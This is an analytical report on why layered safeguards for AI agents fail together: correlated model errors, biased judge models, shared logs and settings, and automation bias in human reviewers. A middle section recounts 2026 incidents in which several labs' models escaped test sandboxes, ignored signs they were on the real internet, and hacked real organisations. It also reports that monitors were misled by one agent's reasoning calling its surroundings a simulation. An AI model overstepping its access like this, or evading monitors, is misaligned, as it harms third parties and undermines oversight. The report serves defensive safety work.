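The trios of coding-agent programs would fail much less often if one correct member were enough, as it is in a stack where any layer can block an action. Only 816 of the 17,296 trios, about 5%, consist entirely of programs from the group of 18, so the mean number of failures would fall from 131 to about 20. That is still far more than independent errors would produce, and a company using a real stack would have to deal with false alarms from all three layers.

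Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, studied the two-program version of this arrangement, in which the pair fails only if both programs fail. They collected human solutions to three exercises from an online programming site, written before AI models were in common use, and generated thousands more with 14 models. They reported the improvement in reliability as how many times less often a pair fails than a single program. If a single program fails at rate q, two programs that fail independently would both fail at rate q², an improvement by a factor of 1/q. Dividing 1/q by the measured improvement gives the coincident-failure ratio.

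| Exercise | Failure rate of single programs | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 (length of a number sequence) | 1 in 10,000 | 60 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Factovisors (whether a factorial is divisible by a number) | 1 in 100,000 | 470 | 840 | 250 |

The AI programs were much closer to independence than the human ones for 3n+1, but further from it for Factovisors. The third exercise, Factors and Factorials, resembled Factovisors, with ratios of about 48 for two human programs and 83 for two AI programs at the same failure rate. The very high ratios should be read with some caution, because Almeida and colleagues reached these failure rates by discarding the less reliable programs, and a single type of fault can dominate among those that remain. A ratio of 840 would result if every failure fell on about six of the 5,000 test cases.

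In both exercises in the table, a human program paired with an AI program did better than two human programs or two AI programs. For 3n+1, this is because human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 cases, while programs from commercial AI models failed on them only about 2.5% of the time. In some groups of 3n+1 programs, the two programs in a mixed pair even failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible in theory. But the human programmers worked without AI help, so the advantage may shrink for people who now write code with it.

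### Test questions and forecasts

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers from more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard from Stanford with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13%. Agreement was higher among models from the same company or with the same base architecture, and among more accurate models, even from different companies.

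Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so the 60% doesn't measure how often both are wrong, and these figures are not the chance that a second monitor repeats the first one's mistake. A monitor that sorts commands into harmful and harmless can give only one wrong answer for each command, so two such monitors always agree when both are wrong. A stack's reliability depends on how often both are wrong about the same command.

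The random baseline also makes agreement between models look more significant than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult questions, and found 160 that every model got wrong. All 37 models chose the same wrong option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. At least part of this agreement came from flaws in the test.

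Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure takes only the agreement above chance, as a share of the most there could be:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

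A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer. The two monitors with identical blind spots each missed 6.9% of harmful commands and jointly missed 3.6%. If only right-or-wrong verdicts are counted, their similarity on those commands would be about 0.49.

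Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. They warn that this endangers oversight because, as models improve, people find it harder to spot their errors and rely more on other models to do so, while those models increasingly make the same errors.

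Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code. Their stronger models had less in common with other models than the weaker ones did. Manual inspection suggested that this was because weak models all made the same simple errors, such as using an algorithm too slow for large inputs. Both results could be right, because improvement may first remove crude errors that many models share, and whether the models also share the subtler errors that remain may depend on the task. The two leaderboard studies also used models available by early 2025, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest systems, so it is unsettled whether the best current models are becoming more alike in their errors.

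*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from the task itself. If three well-informed forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three have the same error although none reasoned badly. The gap between models and people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone, but the human figures come from a different study.

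### Models that judge other models

A model acting as a judge has a job much closer to a monitor's. Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognise and favour their own output, so many developers choose a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues later tested whether that is enough. They had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. They then compared the marks with each model's similarity to its judge on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

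All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This was partly because the better models also tended to resemble the judges, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between resemblance and marks remained. In one example, a large Qwen model marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

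Kim and colleagues treated a judge's own answers as the answer key, so a wrong answer passed whenever the judge had given the same one. Suppose a judge and another model both miss the same 15 of 100 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The judge then accepts nine wrong answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is different.

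A judge model may favour a related model's work because the style is familiar or because both models make the same mistake. Hiding or rewriting the style could reduce the first bias but would not correct a shared mistake.

### Where the shared errors come from

Ghanem argues that a company cannot assume two models are independent just because they come from different vendors, and lists what the models may still have in common, starting with training data. Most developers train on much the same public text and code, which contain the same common mistakes. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. It found security weaknesses in at least 62% of the programs and broadly the same coding errors in all nine models. A model trained on thousands of examples of a faulty pattern is likely both to write it and to accept it when checking someone else's work.

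Models may also share an origin, because developers often build several products on one base model or train a new model on the output of an older one (distillation). On the Helm leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement of a direct link between the two, but a customer who bought both for variety would have got almost none.

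Later training can also make models more alike, because developers often use similar methods and tests when they train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased more strongly with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. They also concluded that changing the architecture alone may not restore variety. These findings are consistent with later training contributing to the similarity, but none of these studies varied safety training alone and measured the result.

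Finally, models may share errors because they work from the same specification. In the interceptor experiment, the specification didn't say which of two equivalent angles a program should compare with a threshold. Rounding could make the choice affect the result, and some Gemini programs failed because they chose differently from the reference program. In the Factors and Factorials exercise, nearly all the test cases were hard for programs written by AI but not for those written by people. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to constraints such as the exact layout of the output, which the models missed regardless of the quality of their algorithms.

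For a monitor, the specification is the policy or grading rubric that defines a harmful action. Suppose the company's policy defines a test account as any account with no login for a year, and both the agent and the monitor receive this policy. A paying customer whose software connects automatically may never log in. The agent deletes that customer's account and the monitor approves, both correctly following the policy. A monitor from another vendor would also approve the deletion, because the error is in the policy.

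### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Safety training is also a layer, and developers often plan to combine several techniques. Dung and Mai examined which conditions would cause each of seven techniques to fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its output. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another model's ratings, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker models and trains a stronger model on the combined result. Representation engineering alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its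 own.

A safety technique may fail under several conditions. Developers may refuse to bear the cost of safety. Models may become extremely capable, or their capabilities may jump suddenly. They may learn early in training to fake good intentions, or may collude with one another. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Checking a task may be no easier than doing it. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to that condition.

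| Technique | Cost of safety | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
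| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training are marked as vulnerable to almost the same conditions, so combining them would give little protection against those they share. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only weakness marked for both is poor generalization to new situations. That weakness threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception, Scientist AI, would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to build it.

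Many cells in the table rest on debatable judgements. The claim that debate exposes deception relies on formal results under idealised conditions, and nobody had shown debate working as part of a leading general-purpose model. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work at any level of capability because it acts directly on the mechanisms behind a behaviour. This assumes people can find those mechanisms in much more capable systems. Their table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their text describes it as possibly prone to both. Changing those two cells would give it four weaknesses instead of two and make it look much less attractive.

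The cells also don't give probabilities. A "yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, so a remote possibility counts as much as a likely one. The table therefore can't provide a value for β or a joint failure rate. It is mainly useful for spotting a shared weakness before a developer adopts another technique that has it too.

### What carries over to monitors

None of these experiments tested a monitor watching an agent act. Knight and Leveson, Ron et al., Nogueira et al. and Almeida et al. all tested computer programs. Kim et al. and Goel et al. relied mainly on test questions, including in their work on judges.

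The results on code should carry over best when the harm comes from a misunderstanding. Suppose the coding agent writes a deletion command that is meant to skip active customers but matches those whose last-login date is blank. A monitor reading the command can catch the error only if it understands how the command treats blank dates, which the agent did not. If both models learned the same wrong habit, the monitor will probably miss the error.

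But checking a command is sometimes much easier than writing one, and in those cases shared gaps in coding knowledge matter less. For example, a monitor may flag a routine clean-up that is about to remove several thousand records without identifying why it would remove so many. Unlike a program that has to give one exact answer, a monitor also usually gives a score, so the company can lower the alert threshold to catch more of the doubtful cases, though this also produces more false alarms.

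The experiments with judges are closer to monitoring, because a judge assesses another model's work without being given the right answer. They support the worry that a monitor will be too lenient towards a similar agent. But the judges assessed whether answers were correct, while a monitor has to assess whether actions are dangerous. A model might give the same wrong answer as the agent to a chemistry problem and still flag an attempt to copy customer records to an outside address.

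The evidence is weakest for deliberate harm. The programs in these experiments contained unintentional mistakes, and no model was trying to hide anything from its checker. An agent trying to get a harmful action past a monitor might predict the monitor more easily if both were built on the same model, but such a monitor might also be better at recognising the agent's methods. Results on geometry and contest problems can't show which effect is larger.

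In nearly every comparison, models fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In code, using a different model reduces shared failures more than using a different prompt. The direction of these findings is consistent enough to plan around, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over from one setting to another. Across just two small exercises, the coincident-failure ratio for pairs of AI programs ranged from 3 to about 840.

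## Shared evidence, infrastructure and settings

Layers in the coding-agent system can fail together when they share evidence, infrastructure, settings or suppliers. A company that buys its agent and its monitor from different developers lowers the risk of correlated model errors, but it may still connect both to the same log, network and test switch.

### Evidence that the agent supplies

Suppose the agent describes its deletion command as "removing 312 unused test accounts", but the command matches several thousand paying customers. The monitor reads this description before the command, the approver sees it in the request, and the weekly reviewer sees it in the log. All three can also see the command, but its text doesn't show how many accounts it matches, so their only count comes from the agent they are checking.

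Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a chance to measure an effect of this kind after an accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests that should have had no internet access, and broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later ran the transcripts through several monitors that had not been used during the tests.

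One of these monitors uses Claude Opus 4.8 to judge transcripts after the event. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the agent, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor could therefore recognise the harm from the actions, but the agent's reasoning made it less likely to do so.

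But hiding the reasoning does not always help. In another incident, the monitor flagged nothing in an internal research model's tool calls and results, and caught the incident only because the model wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and raise an alert if either run flags a problem, but this would take more computing and produce more false alarms. Three transcripts are too few to show how well that would work. For the coding agent, a simpler remedy is to have the database count the matching accounts before the deletion runs and show the approver that count next to the agent's figure.

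People can supply the misleading evidence too. Anthropic also tested a classifier that checks each action before it runs. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, and the classifier had been instructed not to block such exercises. The people who set up the test had given the agent and the classifier the same incorrect description of the situation.

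### A fault tree for a shared log pipeline

Layers often also share infrastructure. If the monitor and the alerting service log in with the same credential, both stop working when it expires, and no alert goes out about either. Even more layers can depend on the same log pipeline, the software that collects records and delivers them to whoever reads them.

Suppose the monitor, the approver and the on-call responder can each stop a harmful command, and each independently fails 5% of the time. All three get their information through one log pipeline, which is down 1% of the time. During an outage, the agent keeps working and none of the three can stop it. Multiplying the three individual failure rates gives a 0.0125% chance that all three fail together, but that figure excludes pipeline outages.

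A fault tree puts it back in. At the top is the event the company wants to avoid, a harmful command that gets past every layer. This requires all three layers to fail, so an AND gate joins them. Each layer fails if it has a fault of its own or if the pipeline is down, so an OR gate sits beneath each one. Writing M, A and R for the layers' own failures and P for an outage of the pipeline, the tree is

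(M or P) and (A or P) and (R or P)

A cut set is any combination of events that is enough to cause the top event. "M and P" is a cut set here, but it contains more than it needs, because P is enough alone. A minimal cut set is one from which nothing can be removed. Multiplying out the expression and discarding the combinations with superfluous events leaves two minimal cut sets, {P} and {M, A, R}. The probability of joint failure is therefore

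0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ = 1.01%

This figure is 81 times the simple product, and nearly 99% of it comes from the pipeline. A shared event that forms a minimal cut set by itself usually matters most because its probability, like the shared term in the beta-factor model, is not multiplied by the probability of any other event. The table compares ways of improving the design.

| Change | Joint failure |
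|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| Halve each layer's own failure rate to 2.5% | 1.00% |
| Add a fourth layer that reads the same pipeline | 1.00% |
| Halve the pipeline's downtime | 0.51% |
| Give one layer its own source of information | 0.06% |
| Make one layer block everything while the pipeline is down | 0.01% |

The last option removes {P} from the list of cut sets, but it stops the agent's work for about seven hours a month. The company has to decide whether that downtime is acceptable.

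Measuring each layer separately would not reveal the problem, just as it would not for monitors that share blind spots. Each layer would fail on 5.95% of harmful commands, counting outages, and the product of those rates is 0.021%, still about 48 times too low. The beta-factor model gives the right answer with β at about 0.17, but somebody has to know that value first, and the model doesn't show that the pipeline needs fixing. Testing all three layers together could also miss the problem. If the outages come in one seven-hour block each month, a thousand seeded faults sent in one afternoon could all arrive while the pipeline is working.

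The tree contains only the dependencies somebody thought to draw, so it can miss others. An analyst who enters "monitor fails" as a single event, without asking what the monitor needs to work, will get 0.0125% again. The calculation also assumes that harmful commands are no more common during an outage, which may be wrong if the agent improvises when services are missing.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

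Monitoring software can itself cause the shared failure. OpenAI's incident report *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes more than four hours in which the company's services degraded badly or stopped. A new telemetry service, which collects measurements from running machines, caused the failure. OpenAI had installed it to improve reliability.

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters of computers managed by Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which engineers use to administer it, and a data plane, which does the work for customers. The telemetry service caused every machine to send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and these requests took more computing power in larger clusters. In the large clusters, thousands of machines sent them at once and overwhelmed the control plane.

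The data plane could run largely without the control plane, except that services used DNS to look up one another's addresses, and DNS depended on the control plane. Each machine kept temporary copies of the addresses, so most services kept working until the copies expired over the next 20 minutes. This delay hid the problem while OpenAI was still rolling out the change. OpenAI had found no problem in an earlier trial on a test cluster because the fault appeared only above a certain cluster size. It had also checked in advance how much processor time and memory the new service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

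The alerts reached engineers at 3:13 p.m., three minutes before customers felt any effect, and the engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. OpenAI's timeline shows that the rollout continued until 3:20. To fix the problem, the engineers had to remove the telemetry service, but that required the control plane, which the service had made unreachable. They tried several ways of reducing the load in parallel, including shrinking the clusters and blocking requests to the control plane. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

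Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) counts the outage as another case in which a subsystem meant to improve reliability behaved unexpectedly. For safeguards, it matters at least as much that the remedy was blocked. Suppose the coding agent overloads the servers that run it, and the responder's command to halt it has to pass through those servers. The responder would get the alert on time but be unable to stop the agent. OpenAI planned an emergency route to the control plane that would work in any circumstances. It also planned to stop the data plane from depending on the control plane for critical work. The coding agent's company would need something similar, such as a way to revoke the agent's access without going through the overloaded servers.

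### Settings that turn off several layers

A single setting can disable several working layers at once. Suppose the coding agent has a test mode that turns off the monitor and the approval step so that developers can run thousands of trials without waiting, and somebody leaves it on in production 2% of the time. During that time, only the responder can stop a harmful command, and the responder misses 5% of them. Even with a perfect log pipeline, about 0.11% of harmful commands get through overall, about nine times the 0.0125% that the company expects.

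Timeouts can have the same effect without anyone touching a switch. One team may let a command run if the monitor hasn't returned a score within two seconds. Another may treat a request as approved if nobody answers within ten minutes. Each rule is understandable by itself, since it keeps one slow component from holding up all the work. But when four hundred requests arrive in one morning, both time limits may expire for the same command. Both layers then fail open and the command runs, whereas it would have waited if either layer had failed closed.

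In the tests that went wrong, Anthropic had deliberately turned off the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse, in order to measure what the models could do. Anthropic accepts that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of that environment. It also notes that such tests reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles. These tests therefore had the fewest safeguards even though they gave the models the most incentive to look for a way out.

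Anthropic says that its ordinary safeguards would have blocked the incidents. This is probably true, but they would have done so by stopping the test itself. When Anthropic replayed the transcripts, its cybersecurity classifiers triggered almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. Given only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. An evaluation needs a monitor that can distinguish an attack on the practice target from an attack on somebody else. Anthropic has since built monitors that block escapes from a test environment. They reliably catch these incidents, but they were also designed in response to them.

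A wrong setting can also stay in place for months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters stayed off from May 2025 until April 2026. This affected only one safeguard, but a wrong setting that disabled several could go unnoticed in the same way.

### Several AI companies and one contractor

If the coding agent's company buys its monitor and alerting service from one vendor, a faulty update from that vendor can disable both. A supplier can also pass the same weakness to several customers. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all reported that their models had broken into real systems during tests run by or with Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models before release. Most of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's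 computers.

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by 24 July. In August, it found a fourth in transcripts that its first search, carried out by an AI agent, had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

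Meta said "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given its Muse Spark 1.1 model access to the internet, in a statement quoted by Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026). Google confirmed three incidents with its Gemini model only on 18 September. It had judged that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

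| Company | Incidents | When they happened | When the company found out | Unnoticed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | One in January, the others from April onwards | July for three, August for the January one | About three months for the April case, seven for the January one |
| Meta | 1 | Possibly May | Probably late July, from Irregular | About two months, if it was in May |
| Google | 3 | May | End of July | About two months |

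The date for Meta comes from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which places all four companies' incidents in May. That is wrong for Anthropic's cases, which occurred in January and April, so the date for Meta is uncertain too.

The incidents were rare and hard to distinguish from the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Monitors flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking exercise, so a real break-in triggers one alert among many. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its transcripts, after the fact. The three incidents it found in July involved six runs. If it had reviewed a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

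The victims did not raise the alarm either, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The shared supplier, Irregular, did help spread the warning. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it told the other developers that month. Meta learned of its own case only through this notice.

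### Whether there was a common fault

The labs shared a supplier, Irregular. Anthropic and Meta both name it, as does OpenAI in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Google's statement refers only to a "training partner", but *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed to Axios that the Gemini incidents involved the same security issues. In all the accounts, the models also had internet access that somebody had not intended them to have.

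Irregular goes further and attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue that began in a single evaluation scenario. Its staff had invented a company name for that scenario without realising that it matched a real domain, so some models attacked the real company. This explanation may be accurate for that scenario, and it fits OpenAI's account, Google's and one of Anthropic's incidents. It doesn't fit Anthropic's other incidents, because the first three came from three different scenarios and the fourth from another challenge, and only one of the four depended on a matching name.

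The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been, and cites security experts who thought key questions remained open. Sabin's article reports an unnamed source's claim that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. If so, the open connection may have had different causes for different customers. The incidents are therefore known to share a supplier and a condition, unintended internet access, but the only evidence for a single shared fault is Irregular's claim. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents and may settle part of the question. The cause affects which repair is needed, because renaming one fictional company would not fix an unclear agreement about who checks the network.

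Constantin argues that four companies losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do, whereas one misconfigured environment is evidence of a problem with managing suppliers. Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later changed its mind. The environment had failed, but so had the models' own restraint, because the models had disregarded strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks.

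These two failures were not independent. Anthropic's instructions stated that there was no internet access, so once the connection was open, they gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A prohibition would have applied whether or not the network was closed. In replays of Opus 4.7's run, it acted against the real target about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23% when Anthropic inserted a notice from the target that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit instruction from the operator. Mythos 5 was less responsive to hints and stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

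## Human reviewers who depend on the system they review

Many companies rely on people to catch what their software misses. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems they studied relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). A human reviewer looks like a good extra layer because a person shares no training data with the monitor and doesn't need its servers.

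But the coding agent's approver reads the monitor's score before forming a judgement, sees only what the request includes, and has more requests waiting. If the monitor's mistakes make the approver's more likely, their errors have positive covariance, which raises the joint miss rate.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict without checking it enough. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured this bias with 80 students in a simulated cockpit. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

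The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid failed to respond to 2.44 of those six on average (41%), and students without it to only 0.18 (3%), although both groups had the same instruments and faced the same events. The aid and the students using it both missed 2.44% of all events, nearly 14 times the 0.18% that a designer would have predicted by testing the aid and the unaided students separately and multiplying their miss rates of 6% and 3%.

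On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these recommendations on average, and 23% followed all six, even though the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid could be wrong. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A company that only tells its approvers that the monitor makes mistakes may be telling them something they already believe, without getting them to check the monitor.

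Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. But they made many more mistakes on the events where the aid failed, which is where a second layer needs to work.

Adding a second person may not reduce the errors people make when they rely on automation. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had failed to announce, and just as likely to follow its wrong directions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions, but no less likely to miss unannounced events. A plausible reason is that a recommendation gives people something to check and a missing alert doesn't. The crew members also shared the aid, so when it failed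 to give an alert, neither was prompted to check. Two approvers who read the same monitor score are in the same position.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots using airline-style automation in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable, so this doesn't show that the feeling causes better checking. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An approver may likewise be sincere but wrong in claiming to have checked how many accounts a command matched.

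### Radiologists given wrong advice

Radiologists are a closer match for professional reviewers than students are. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

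| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was correct. A company that tested its approvers only when the monitor was working well would therefore see little reason to pay for experienced ones, even though they are more than twice as likely to be right when the monitor is wrong.

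The experiment compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so the gap may partly reflect correct suggestions helping readers. The simulated product was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, and people might respond differently to rarer errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports similar results for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

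Experience protected readers from false AI markings in one smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. On the scans with false markings, the share that inexperienced readers rated "unremarkable" fell from 63% to 23% when they saw the markings, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, and these errors would cause false alarms rather than missed aneurysms.

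### The arithmetic of alerts

Even a reviewer with no automation bias can miss harmful actions for lack of time. Suppose the company's agents now take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, so every day it sends the reviewers nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At three minutes each, these alerts take about 50 hours to review, which is full-time work for more than six people.

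Suppose the company has three reviewers, who can read 480 alerts in a total of 24 hours. They miss 10% of the harmful commands they read, and any command that nobody reads in time runs. The human miss rate here is the share of harmful commands sent to the reviewers that they fail to stop.

| Monitor's false-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Hours needed | Human miss rate | Harmful actions that get through, out of 10 |
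|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 109 | 5 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.5% | 509 | 25 | 15% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 1,009 | 50 | 57% | 6.1 |
| 2% | 2,009 | 100 | 78% | 8.1 |

In every row, the reviewers are equally skilled and the monitor catches the same nine harmful actions. The increase in false alarms alone raises the human miss rate from 10% to 78%.

A monitor that catches fewer harmful actions can make the company safer. One that catches only 70%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, misses three of the ten harmful actions. But the reviewers can read all 107 of its alerts and stop about 6.3 of the other seven. In total, 3.7 harmful actions get through, compared with 6.1 under the more sensitive monitor. If the company compared the monitors only by how many harmful actions each caught, it would choose the more sensitive one and let more harmful actions through.

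Reviewers could reduce the damage by reading the highest-scoring alerts first, provided that harmful commands usually score higher than false alarms. They could also spend 86 seconds on each alert instead of three minutes, though they would probably miss more harmful commands. If every flagged command had to wait for a reviewer's answer, none would run unread, but the backlog would grow by more than 500 commands a day, nearly all of them harmless.

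Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They add that reviewing agents often requires knowledge of the business as well. When a monitor flags a bank's agent for rejecting a client, the reviewer has to decide whether the rejection was defensible or discriminatory, which may take more than three minutes.

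A company can't work out how many reviewers it needs from the agent's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's.

### Rare targets and fading attention

The table assumes that reviewers who have time to read an alert always miss 10% of the harmful commands. They would probably miss more as real alerts became rarer. When only nine alerts in 1,009 are real, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99.1% of the time.

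Signal-detection theory, a standard way of modelling such decisions, gives an idea of how strong this pull can be. Suppose each command gives the reviewer an impression of danger that can be written as a number. The numbers for harmless commands follow a bell curve around 0, and those for harmful commands follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects any command above some threshold. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

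1 + ½ ln(harmless alerts ÷ harmful alerts)

If half the alerts are real, the best threshold is 1 and the reviewer misses 16% of harmful commands. If nine in 109 are real, the best threshold is 2.2 and the reviewer misses 58%. If nine in 1,009 are real, it is about 3.4 and the reviewer misses 91%. The reviewer's ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones is the same in all three cases.

The solution is to treat a missed harm as much worse than an unnecessary rejection. A reviewer who considers it 100 times as bad should lower the threshold to about 1.05, which cuts the miss rate to 17%. But the reviewer will then also reject about 146 harmless commands a day, and the people waiting for them will complain. Whether the reviewer keeps the threshold that low depends on how the company responds to those complaints.

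The numbers in this model are invented, but radiologists worry about the same mechanism. AI triage sorts scans by how likely they are to show cancer, so some reading lists contain far more cancers than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that this shifts radiologists' thresholds without their noticing.

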